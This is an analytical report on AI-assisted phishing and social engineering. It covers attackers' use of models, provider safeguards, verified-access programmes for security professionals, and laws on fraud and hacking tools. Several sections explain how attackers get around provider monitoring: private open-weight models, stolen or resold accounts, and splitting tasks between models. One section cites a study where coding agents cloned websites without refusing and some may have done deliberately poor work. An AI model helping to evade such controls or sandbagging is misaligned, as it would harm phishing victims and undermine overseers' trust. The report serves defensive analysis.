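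Attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, for research and for solving technical problems, according to a May 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. Some had a model map out who works in a large company's finance, security or personnel department and which outside firms the company deals with. Google's analysts say this helps attackers tailor phishing to people who have administrator rights or can reach sensitive data. One attacker asked for the exact make and model of a target's computer and for photographs of the person using it.

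Google also sees attackers moving from chatbots to agents that carry out several steps themselves. Its main example is a group with suspected links to China that used agents against a Japanese technology firm. Those agents looked for weaknesses in computer systems and did not try to deceive anyone.

Cases from Google and Anthropic show that the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people use them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that open accounts automatically to give attackers anonymous access to premium models, so one person may be behind many accounts. Attackers can also use a victim's account. In one of the cases that Anthropic reported in September, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

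### Who publishes the figures, and why

| Publisher | Can see | Cannot see | Gains from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit sellers | their own software and customers | how the kit compares with others | sales, so they have reason to exaggerate |
| Security companies | attacks on their own customers, and kits they obtain | who wrote a message, and attacks elsewhere | customers for their products |
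| AI companies | what users ask of their own models | other models, and usually what happens to victims | a reputation for vigilance |
| Compilers of breach statistics | incidents that someone investigated and shared | unreported incidents, and most fraud against individuals | attention for their security business |
| Trade press | press releases and interviews | the underlying data, in most cases | readers |

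These interests affect which figures become prominent, though they don't make the figures false. Huntress offers its full EvilTokens report in exchange for a reader's contact details, and a figure of 1,380% is more likely to attract readers than a modest one. The company also has some credibility because it had to respond to the attacks, blocking the first hosting company's addresses for more than 60,000 customer environments during the March wave.

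Reporting dangerous misuse benefits Anthropic by making its models look powerful and its investigators competent, but it also hurts the company by showing that its product helped criminals and spies. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the Russian case, which embarrasses it. Its statement that no cyber attacker in the September report misused its most capable models is more convenient for the company, and outsiders cannot check it.

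Verizon's most relevant finding is that the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely changed over the past few years, even though an earlier edition of the study found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Verizon has a security business, and this finding does little to help it sell protection against AI.

### New attackers or cheaper attacks

Kyle Hanslovan, the head of Huntress, told Axios that automating so much of an operation with AI "democratizes access to anybody". Anthropic likewise argues that individuals now run campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. Its data on banned accounts offer some support. The least skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20, a smaller gap than one would expect if skill still decided what a person could attempt.

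But the number of techniques shows only what people asked about, and a beginner who asks Claude for help with 16 techniques may fail at all of them. Phishing services also let beginners run attacks without language models. Huntress writes that aspiring criminals now need only a budget, not skills, but this is true of any kit that someone else builds and maintains. EvilTokens' phishing pages, for instance, worked without the chatbot.

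The other view is that AI mainly makes familiar attacks cheaper. Verizon tested this by counting how many known malicious programs already used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques appeared in one program or none. Its analysts conclude that attackers use AI mostly to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. The stable share of breaches that involve phishing is also consistent with this view, as is the cost of about three cents per personalised email in the Braunschweig experiment.

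Phishing's constant share of breaches doesn't rule out an increase in phishing, because the total number of breaches may have grown. Verizon's breach data also leave out fraud against individuals, and its analysts say AI may have raised success rates there without their noticing. That fraud includes romance scams, where a model's ability to sustain long, fluent conversations should help most.

Describing attacks with a catalogue of known techniques is also bound to make them look familiar. Guru and colleagues illustrate this with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used at least as many. It still received the maximum risk score of 100, because an AI agent had linked the techniques together and carried them out with little human help. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals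 had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that AI had probably helped develop the exploit. It was the first such case the group knew of.

Neither of these examples depended on a new way of deceiving people. The pretexts in the 2026 cases, such as a document to sign, a construction bid or a software update, all predate language models. The evidence that AI makes known social engineering attacks cheaper is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has created a new kind of attacker. Researchers can measure costs and working time directly. To show that AI has created new attackers, they would need to know what those people could do before they had the model, and none of these publishers reports that.

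Both views could still be right, because beginners would probably start with familiar attacks, and people who once found fraud too much work may try it if it takes less effort. The backgrounds of EvilTokens' roughly 1,000 customers could help settle this. If most had never committed fraud before subscribing, the service brought new people into the trade, though it would remain unclear whether the chatbot or the rest of the kit attracted them. If most had come from older kits such as Tycoon2FA, it mainly gave experienced criminals a faster tool.

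## Access controls run by model providers

Several of the phishing kits sold in 2026 send their requests to commercial models, so the companies that run those models can refuse requests and monitor or close accounts. They use several layers of control, each of which works with different information.

### From the usage policy to the ban

The usage policy sets the rules that the other layers enforce. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits phishing, including websites that imitate real ones, and compiling a dossier on someone to harass or harm them. According to ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the same rules to agents and adds, for example, that an agent must not impersonate anyone without consent. Providers write such policies themselves, in addition to whatever the law requires. A policy informs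 honest users of the limits and gives the company grounds to close an account, but it does not detect violations.

The next layer is the model's own refusal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how policy specialists work with the training teams so that Claude learns to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. Because the model works only from the conversation, it cannot check whether a user who claims to be a security tester is one, and it normally has no record of what the same person asked for in earlier conversations.

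Classifiers are separate models that check what users send to the main model and what it answers. A provider can run several at once, each looking for one kind of harm. If a classifier finds a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. The provider can also choose how cautious a classifier should be. Anthropic says it gave the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model a wider "safety margin" than before, which blocks more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

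Pattern analysis examines an account's whole history. In one method, hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each interaction and then examines the summaries together. Anthropic uses it to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. The method needs stored conversations, but some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none.

An identity check ties an account to a person or company, for instance by comparing a passport with a live photograph. Most chatbot users never go through one. The check helps the provider decide which safeguards to apply to a user, but it doesn't show what that user will do next.

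When a provider suspects a violation, it can respond in steps. Anthropic may warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but the person behind a banned account may open another.

In the last layer of control, providers share indicators, which are traces such as a web domain or an internet address that other companies can look for in their own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues that an AI company's findings are especially useful to hosting companies, software developers and social media platforms. This is plausible for social engineering because no single company can follow the whole attack. The model's provider has the draft of a message, the email provider has the delivered copy and the bank has the payment, and each may look ordinary by itself. Sharing also spreads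 mistakes. If criminals send their messages through a small firm's hijacked website, several companies may block the firm.

### The same request from four people

People with different purposes could use the same words to ask a model who runs the accounts department of a medium-sized company, what she is working on and how to write her a friendly email. A salesperson might want to offer her invoicing software. A journalist might be looking into late payments to suppliers. A security tester might have the company's written permission to try to deceive her, and a fraudster might want her to change a supplier's bank details.

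Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes people who posed as hiring managers and asked Claude to rewrite their clumsy English so that it read like a native speaker's. Many honest people make the same request. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not confirm that the scam had deceived any job seekers.

Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes a small group of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. They used ChatGPT to write to American state officials and policy analysts, inviting them to paid consultations. Consulting firms send similar invitations, but the accounts also asked about individual Americans, the locations of federal buildings and face-swapping software, which was harder to explain. In another case, OpenAI disabled accounts that had drafted persuasive emails to academic and industry contacts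 in several languages. The same users had asked for help with tools that scan other people's computer systems for weaknesses.

A single request is rarely enough to identify a fraudster, because most similar requests are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 requests to research and email someone comes from a fraudster, and that a classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent requests and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and 9,999 honest ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so a provider that blocked every flagged request would mostly block honest users, such as salespeople.

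An account's history helps because each further flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 90 (0.9 ÷ 0.01). After *k* flags, the odds are

(1 ÷ 9,999) × 90ᵏ

One flag gives a probability of 0.9%, two give 45% and three give 98.6%. This calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but a salesperson writes much the same email all day, and a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. An account's history is therefore most informative when its requests differ in kind, such as a request for consultation invitations and another for face-swapping software.

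Some of Anthropic's rules depend on a user's purpose or authorization, which users know but software cannot easily determine from their requests alone. In its account of the Fable 5 safeguards, Anthropic classes open-source intelligence, including the identification of people, as "low-risk dual use". It expects to allow many such requests, but the safety margin still blocks a large fraction. Penetration testing is in a riskier category, where Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The usage policy likewise permits journalism, provided that it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose such as tracking a person without consent.

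### How often coding agents refuse

In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested how models respond to a request that could be legitimate or malicious. They ran 40 models as coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves, and asked each to copy an existing website, as a spear phisher might. Each model tried five times, and the researchers report that none refused.

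The experiment shows that agents rarely refuse a request that might be harmful, but it provides little evidence of how they would treat one that plainly is. The researchers did not present the request as criminal, and web developers have many legitimate reasons to copy the look of existing pages. A model that refused to copy any website would also get a perfect score, despite being useless to a web designer. A more informative test would include both openly fraudulent and harmless requests, and would count wrongful refusals of the harmless ones.

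Models that were willing to do the task did not always succeed. For the 37 models whose results the paper lists, 82 of 185 attempts (44%) produced a page that ran. Most of the working pages were poor copies. On the paper's scale, where the best copy scores 100% and the worst 0%, 17 of the 21 models with a working page scored 31% or less. The researchers suggest that some models may have recognised the potential for misuse and done bad work on purpose. One commercial model produced only about 520 tokens (short pieces of text) and no working page, which looks more like a refusal or a technical fault than a serious attempt. A count of refusals can miss this kind of behaviour.

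The refusal rate also depends on the task. Gemini refused to list professors' contact details for Kim and colleagues, although that is hardly more suspicious than copying a website. Both experiments used models that are now old. The newest that Malloy and Tegawende tested date from around the end of 2025, and current models may refuse more or less often. Users can also circumvent refusals, so a high refusal rate on plain requests would overstate the protection.

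### Verified access for security professionals

If the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a provider can check who is making it. OpenAI began doing this for cybersecurity work in February 2026 with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme relied on automated identity checks, and the company later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI thinks access should depend on who uses a tool, how they use it and the grounds for trusting them.

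The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. Blue reduces refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work like analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. It reduces refusals on more models, including the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber. Access to the more recent GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval.

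Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access with a description of their work and either a photo ID or a business registration, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for penetration testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is attacking systems with permission. A firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of a recent job, such as a redacted report or a client reference. Up to 75 people per organisation can use this tier. Specialized Access, for tests of systems such as power grids, is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

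Google launched its programme on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members can get models before other customers do. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Gemini 4 Argon went first to selected defenders. At the end of October, Google also limited Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders for the time being (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

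| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Google Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals (Blue only) and organisations | Individuals (Defense only) and organisations | Organisations |
| Main proof | Identity check; for organisations, details of the business and its intended use | Photo ID or business registration; accreditation or evidence of past work for Red Team Access | Background check on the organisation |
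| What members get | Fewer refusals; specialised models with Red | Looser cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Gemini models for cybersecurity, and early access to new ones |
| Work for clients | Only on systems whose owner has authorised it; clients get no access | Needs separate approval | No sharing or resale of access |
| Social engineering tests | Not listed, but the terms exempt authorised testing | Not listed; the rules point both ways | Not listed, but the programme permits "authorized threat simulation" |

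All three companies reserve the right to reject applicants, and Anthropic gives reasons for doing so. In an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic writes that it considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are sensible, but some competent testers may be unable to satisfy them because of the country they work in.

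### Whether the programmes cover deception

None of the three programmes lists social engineering tests among its permitted uses. OpenAI's terms come closest to covering them. They classify social engineering as "cyber abuse" but exempt authorised security testing, including planning simulated attacks, as long as it causes no real harm. A tester with a client's written consent should therefore be able to prepare a phishing exercise. The additional terms for government users prohibit phishing without repeating the exemption, so a ministry's own testers appear to have less freedom than a company's.

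Anthropic's rules are harder to interpret. One section of its policy prohibits using social engineering to gain unauthorised access, but exempts tests that the system's owner has authorised. Another section, on fraud, prohibits generating content for phishing or social engineering and has no exemption. Joining the verification programme may not resolve this difference, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says its Fable 5 classifiers don't cover social engineering unless it involves malware or some other technical element, and that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. If the same division applies to the models in the programme, an accredited tester who asks for a plain email about a supplier's new bank details could still trigger safeguards against fraud. Getting help with staff training should be easier, because Anthropic counts security awareness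 training as benign.

This uncertainty probably doesn't hinder testers much. They can write a few emails by hand or use the templates in a tool such as Gophish, and the testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* did not want full automation in social engineering. It would matter more if a client wanted to test how its staff would cope with thousands of individually written messages or with an automated phone call. Testers need a model to simulate these attacks, which criminals would carry out without waiting for approval.

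The programmes also concentrate on a different danger, the use of models to find and exploit software flaws, where the strongest models can do things that other tools cannot. Deceiving a bookkeeper rarely requires the strongest model, since older and smaller ones already drew clicks in the trials. Withholding GPT-6 Cyber or Gemini 4 Carbon from criminals may well prevent break-ins, but it does little to stop convincing emails. Controls on ordinary accounts, whose users are usually unvetted, are more relevant to social engineering.

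Providers could extend identity checks to all those ordinary accounts, which would make bans harder to evade and give investigators the account holder's name. But hundreds of millions of people would then have to show identification even for everyday tasks such as writing an email, including people who have no identity documents and journalists who need to protect their sources. The verified programmes limit this requirement to professionals who gain something in return. These professionals still give up some privacy, because Anthropic requires most members to let it store their conversations so that it can look for misuse.

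### Models that no provider observes

An attacker can avoid all of these layers by running an open-weight model privately. The model may have been trained to refuse some requests, but nobody can stop the person running it from altering the model. This gap is serious for phishing because small open-weight models were enough for the Braunschweig experiment.

One reply is that many buyers of ready-made kits lack the money and skill to run a model. Flynn, explaining the advantages of Google's programme for defenders, says that teams using smaller open-weight models must build their own tools and infrastructure. Google has a product to sell, but the point applies equally to criminals. The argument is weaker for phishing-as-a-service, because the operator can do this work once for all customers.

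Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, as EvilTokens did with Llama, and that company can examine requests and close accounts much as OpenAI or Google can. Each host decides whether to do this. A host with thin profit margins and no reputation for safety to protect may put less effort into it, and an attacker can move to another host or buy a computer to run the model on.

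Open-weight models may also do worse at the more complicated parts of an attack. In the test by Malloy and Tegawende, none of the five Llama models produced a copied website that ran. But those models were older, and their developers may not have trained them for the programming environment used in the test. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the commercial ones. Commercial models have already lost their advantage in writing short emails, and are likely to keep it longest in tasks where an agent must carry out many steps without an error.

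Controls on commercial models are still worth having if they make attacks slower or more expensive. Makers of phishing kits still connect their kits to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini although free alternatives exist, which suggests that they or their customers see some benefit. That benefit may be quality, convenience, or only the advertising value of a famous name. Refusals and bans take it away from criminals but do not prevent the attack.

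### Stolen and resold accounts

A criminal can also use a commercial model through someone else's account. SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Battles GenAI Criminals to Protect Services* describes a case Microsoft took to court. A group had collected customers' login details exposed on public websites, used them to get into Microsoft's AI services and altered what the services would do. It then sold access to other criminals, with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft referred to harmful and illicit content in general, not to phishing, but the developer of a phishing kit could get access to a model in the same way.

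An identity check offers little protection against misuse by a customer who really is who they claim to be. Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves because they get fewer refusals and the owner's good reputation may delay suspicion.

A provider can still monitor a stolen account, which it can't do with a downloaded model. Microsoft noticed the misuse, revoked the access and strengthened its safeguards. A court order let it seize a website central to the operation, and it expected the seizure to yield evidence about who was behind the scheme and how they made money. A sudden change in an account's requests can also signal misuse. If a dental practice's account starts researching the finance staff of foreign companies at night, the provider can suspect misuse without recognising any single request as fraudulent.

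How well these controls work depends on speed. The criminals in Anthropic's September report had use of one stolen access key for about three weeks. One of the people involved had collected credentials by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching them for secrets that developers had left in the code. Such keys often stay valid until someone replaces them.

The verified programmes have stricter protections against stolen credentials than ordinary accounts do. Anthropic currently lets Defense Access members use only keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting keys from them on 15 December 2026. With a seven-day limit, a thief who had only the key could not have kept using it for three weeks. OpenAI has required a hardware security key from all individual members since 1 October, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Both measures require some effort from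 users, and a member of OpenAI's programme who loses every security key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

Resale is harder to stop when the seller owns the account. All three programmes prohibit members from passing on their access, and Anthropic's general policy also bans unauthorised resale. A provider has to infer from the traffic that one account serves many people, but a legitimate business that has built a product on the model can produce similar traffic. If the credentials are stolen, closing the account may deprive the company that pays for it of a service its own customers rely on, so a provider has reason to replace the key and ask questions before it bans anyone.

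### One attack from the provider's side

A toolkit might research a company's finance staff, choose a pretext, exchange messages with an employee and then search her hijacked mailbox for a payment to redirect. How much of this activity a model's provider could observe depends on which model the toolkit uses.

The three marks in each cell of the table stand, from left to right, for a toolkit that uses only a commercial model, one that uses only an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines, and one that uses both. In the third toolkit, the commercial model researches people and reads the stolen mail, while the open-weight model devises the pretext and writes the messages. A ● means a fairly clear sign of fraud, a ○ means an ambiguous one, and a – means nothing. The marks are estimates inferred from the cases above, not measurements.

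| Stage | Refusals and classifiers | Account history | Identity check | Shared indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | ○ – ○ | ○ – ○ | ○ – ○ | – – – |
| Pretext | ○ – – | ● – – | ○ – – | – – – |
| Contact | ○ – – | ● – – | ○ – – | ● – – |
| Exploitation | ● – ● | ● – ● | ○ – ○ | ● – ● |

The usage policy and the ban have no columns because neither is a method of observation. The policy defines what counts as a violation, and the provider imposes the ban in response to one.

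When an attacker uses only a commercial model, the research stage looks like a salesperson's research. The activity becomes more suspicious when the account that has just profiled a bookkeeper asks for a message in her supplier's name. During contact, a link in the message may match a domain that another company has already reported. In the last stage, a single request can be enough to indicate an attack, because few honest users upload someone else's correspondence and ask whom they should impersonate. Identity checks are ambiguous evidence at every stage, since an attacker may have stolen a verified user's account. They are more useful afterwards, when investigators want to know whom to question.

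Every table cell for the open-weight toolkit contains a dash. If the attacker rented the model from a hosting company, that company could see as much as a commercial provider does if it monitored use of the model.

When the toolkit uses both models, the commercial provider does not see the messages. It gets an ambiguous sign of misuse during the research, and the first clear sign comes when the attacker uploads the stolen mail. By then the attacker has broken in, but the payment has not gone out. The mail shows which company is affected, so the provider could still warn the company in time.

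## The law on making, supplying and testing with these tools

A model provider can close a customer's account, but it cannot cut off someone who builds a toolkit around an open-weight model. Criminal law still applies to them, because fraud and breaking into someone else's mailbox are crimes whatever software the person uses. Legislators have found it harder to decide when making or supplying the software should itself be a crime, because a bank's training department and a thief can both use Gophish to send the same email.

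### The compromise in the Budapest Convention

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 international treaty on cybercrime, requires member countries to punish people who make, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They rejected a ban limited to programs with no lawful use, because prosecutors could rarely have proved a case, and a ban on all programs, because only the defendant's intention would have separated a crime from ordinary business. They thought the compromise would usually exclude dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses.

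Article 6 also requires that the person act intentionally and without a legal right to do so, and directly intend that someone use the tool for one of the listed crimes. It exempts tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system.

The listed crimes are illegal access, illegal interception, and interference with data or computer systems. Fraud is not among them, and the explanatory report notes that sending an email to a system does not by itself count as access. Article 6 therefore covers a kit that steals session tokens to open mailboxes, but it is unlikely to cover a program that only writes a convincing false message about a supplier's new bank details. Countries may go further than the treaty, or opt out of most of Article 6 if they still punish the sale and distribution of passwords and similar access data.

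### Hacking tools and fraud tools in the UK

Britain has separate offences for the two kinds of tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers articles for breaking into computers or impairing them. An "article" can be any program or data in electronic form. Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining one is an offence if the person intends it for such a crime. A supplier without that intention can also be guilty if they believe someone is likely to use the article for such a crime. The maximum sentence is two years.

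Security companies feared from the start that these offences were broad enough to cover valuable research tools, as Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* reported in 2008. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, narrows the offence somewhat. A supplier who merely suspects misuse is not guilty. Prosecutors should look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, for example whether the supplier sent it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly.

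Other factors in the guidance are whether the author developed the article solely for computer misuse, whether it sells widely through legitimate channels, and whether it has many lawful users. These factors favour established tools such as TrustedSec's SET, which has been downloaded more than two million times. Someone releasing a new tool for honest reasons cannot yet show that it has lawful users.

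The *Fraud Act 2006* is better suited to social engineering. Section 7 covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article knowing that it is designed for use in fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud. The Act's official notes give the example of a device that makes electricity meters malfunction, but an "article" can also be a program or data. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, five times the maximum for making a hacking tool. Under section 6, possession carries up to five years. According to NHS Shropshire, Telford and Wrekin's *Summary Of The Fraud Act*, prosecutors must prove that the person had the article for use in fraud, but a general intention to commit fraud is enough. These sections apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not Scotland.

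Section 2 of the same act makes it a crime to lie dishonestly to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss. It also covers lies submitted to a machine, "with or without human intervention". A forged invoice can therefore be fraudulent even if software reads and pays it without a bookkeeper seeing it. The fraud does not have to work, because prosecutors need not prove any consequences, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006*.

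### Germany's section 202c

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to make, obtain or distribute a program whose purpose is illegally spying on or intercepting data, if this is done to prepare such an offence. The maximum sentence was one year in prison when the section took effect in 2007 and has been two years since 2015. In his *Stellungnahme* to the German parliament on the draft law, Stuckenberg warned that even harmless everyday programs can be used to commit a crime, so a program's mere suitability for crime must not be enough for liability.

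In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's constitutional court declined to take up complaints against § 202c of the Criminal Code (StGB) because the section did not cover what the complainants had done. They included the head of a penetration-testing company, which used some programs from anonymous hacker forums, and a Berlin professor, who let his students download security tools from a public web page and knew that some had misused them. The court held that the section covers a program only if someone wrote or modified it in order to commit the crimes the section refers to, and only if there is objective evidence of that intention. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside the section. The Chaos Computer Club's *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB* explains that most of the programs in the case did not qualify, and that for the rest the complainants lacked the necessary intent.

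The court also held that testers may obtain real malware, even from a dubious forum, if they use it to check a system with the consent of whoever is in charge of it. German law is stricter than the treaty on intent because it requires only that the person accepts that a crime may follow, whereas Article 6 requires direct intent.

Section 202c, like Article 6, doesn't mention fraud. Germany has a similar offence for programs intended for computer fraud, but computer fraud consists of manipulating data processing. A program that only helps someone lie to a bookkeeper fits neither German offence well, although its supplier could be an accomplice if a customer commits fraud.

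| Law | Tool | State of mind | Authorised testing | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Program built primarily for illegal access, interception or interference | Direct intent that someone use it for such a crime | Explicitly exempt | Each country decides |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program or data | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that criminal use is likely | No explicit exemption, but authorised access is not a crime | 2 years |
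| Fraud Act, section 6 | Any program or data for use in fraud | General intention to commit fraud | No explicit exemption, but an honest test is not fraud | 5 years |
| Fraud Act, section 7 | Any program or data for use in fraud | Knowledge of its fraudulent design, or intent | As for section 6 | 10 years |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Program whose purpose is spying on or intercepting data | At least acceptance that a crime may follow | Lawful with the consent of whoever controls the system | 2 years |

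### A maintainer who adds a model connector

Suppose a volunteer maintains an open-source toolkit for authorised tests and adds a connector, code that sends text to a language model and returns the answer. Article 6 would not normally apply, because the toolkit is primarily for testing and the maintainer does not intend it to be used for crime. German law should lead to the same result, since the professor's situation was similar and he even knew of some misuse.

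The legal risk is greatest in Britain, where a supplier can be guilty if he believes that criminal use is likely. The maintainer posts the code openly and must suspect that some criminals will download it, but suspicion alone does not make him guilty. His position gets worse if users write to him about mailboxes they have broken into and he keeps helping them, because a prosecutor can then use the messages to show what he believed.

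The connector proves little, because similar code could add a writing assistant to a word processor. A court would learn more from the rest of the project, such as its documentation, the maintainer's replies to people who ask for help, and any features that no tester would need. A notice that permits only authorised tests supports his account, but would not outweigh evidence that he knew his regular users were thieves.

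### A firm running an authorised test

A testing firm's best protection is the client's written agreement. If the client has authorised access to its own systems, the tester does not commit the crime of unauthorised access, and a program for that test is not an article for use in a crime. Deceiving the employees isn't fraud either, provided the tester isn't trying to take their money or cause them a loss. The firm's fee doesn't make the test fraudulent, because the client knows what it is paying for.

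The client can consent only for itself, so its permission does not cover an employee's private email account or a supplier's mailbox, even if the supplier's name would make a good pretext. Using a real bank's name and logo can also lead to a trademark claim. Data protection law and the model provider's terms apply separately, so the client's permission does not settle whether the tester may upload staff profiles to a chatbot.

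American prosecutors have a policy on good-faith security research, quoted in the CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors*. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and who take care to avoid harm. It guides decisions about when to bring charges and does not create an exemption in the statute. Because it concerns access to computers, it offers little guidance on whether testers may deceive a receptionist.

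An agent adds a difficulty because it might follow a link from the client's system into a supplier's. Under British law, unauthorised access is a crime only if the person knows it is unauthorised, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance says that recklessness is not enough. A tester who did not know that the agent had left the agreed systems would therefore probably not be guilty of that offence. A tester who watched it happen and let it continue would have a much weaker defence. The supplier might have a civil claim in either case, so the written agreement should limit what the agent can reach, and the firm should enforce that limit in software.

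### A seller of a criminal kit

The seller of a kit such as EvilTokens has no comparable defence. If he provides customer support to people who have broken into mailboxes, that is good evidence that he knows what the kit is for. In Britain, section 7 of the Fraud Act applies even if no customer has yet stolen anything. Greig reported that British police arrested two alleged operators of EvilTokens in September on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud. The arrests show that police think the offence fits an AI-assisted kit, but nobody has been convicted in that case, so they don't show that a court agrees.

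The seller could also face charges under the Computer Misuse Act if the kit steals passwords or session tokens. The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider fraud charges for phishing, and says they may choose the offence likely to bring the higher sentence. If the seller trades through a company, the Fraud Act also makes directors and managers liable for offences they consented to. Customers can be guilty of an offence for possessing the kit, even if they haven't sent any messages.

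A seller can commit these offences whether or not a language model does the writing. The main obstacle to prosecution is finding the seller and bringing them to court, because they may live in a country that does not cooperate and have servers in several others.

### Court-ordered seizures in the United States

In the United States, a company harmed by a phishing service can file a civil lawsuit before anyone is arrested, often without knowing who the defendants are. It can ask the judge for a temporary order without warning the defendants, since a warning would give them time to move. The order can require the companies that manage the service's domains to hand over control of them. Anyone who then follows a phishing link sees a seizure notice instead of a false sign-in page.

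Some of these lawsuits rely on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 to fight organised crime. It allows anyone whose business or property has been harmed to sue. The plaintiff must show that the defendants took part in an enterprise through a pattern of listed crimes, such as wire fraud, with at least two such acts within ten years. A successful plaintiff can recover three times the damage. Anonymous criminals abroad will not pay damages, though, so the seizure order is usually more useful against them.

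RICO also lets a plaintiff connect people who did different jobs. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* describes a 2026 case against Amadey, which helps attackers get into computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. Different criminals developed the two programs, but both relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft's investigators found this connection by using AI to analyse the programs, and its lawyers treated the two as one conspiracy. Microsoft disrupted more than 200 servers that controlled infected computers. The approach suits phishing services, which often rent hosting, mailing and stolen access from each other. It could be unfair if a plaintiff included a hosting company that did not know what its customer was doing.

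Microsoft used civil suits against three services that social engineers rented: RaccoonO365, Tycoon 2FA and RedVDS. Microsoft describes the RaccoonO365 case in its announcement and the Tycoon 2FA case in *Defending the gates*. Euronews covers the RedVDS case in *European schools and businesses hit as Microsoft disrupts global cybercrime subscription service*.

| | RaccoonO365 | RedVDS | Tycoon 2FA |
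|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Phishing kits imitating Microsoft | Virtual computers for $24 a month | Phishing kit that also captured login codes |
| Civil action | Federal court in New York | Federal court in Florida, and a first British action by Microsoft | Federal court in New York |
| Seizures | 338 websites | Main server, taken by German authorities | 330 domains |
| Reported harm | At least 5,000 stolen logins since July 2024 | About $40 million in US fraud losses since March 2025 | An estimated 96,000 phishing victims since 2023 |

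AI played a different role in each service. RaccoonO365 advertised an AI service called AI-MailCheck, but the advertisement does not show how well it worked. RedVDS rented out virtual computers, which its customers often combined with generative AI to find valuable targets and imitate email threads. Virtual computers have many legitimate uses, so the case against RedVDS depended on how the business operated and whom it served. Tycoon 2FA became one of the largest phishing services in the world mainly by capturing passwords and login codes in real time, which does not require a language model.

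### How soon the services return

Microsoft expects criminals to rebuild. After the RaccoonO365 seizure, it planned further legal steps in the same case against any new infrastructure, which is quicker than starting another lawsuit. When it announced the action against Tycoon 2FA in March 2026, it reported that RedVDS had lost more than 95% of its infrastructure since January. That figure covers only about two months and comes from the company that brought the case.

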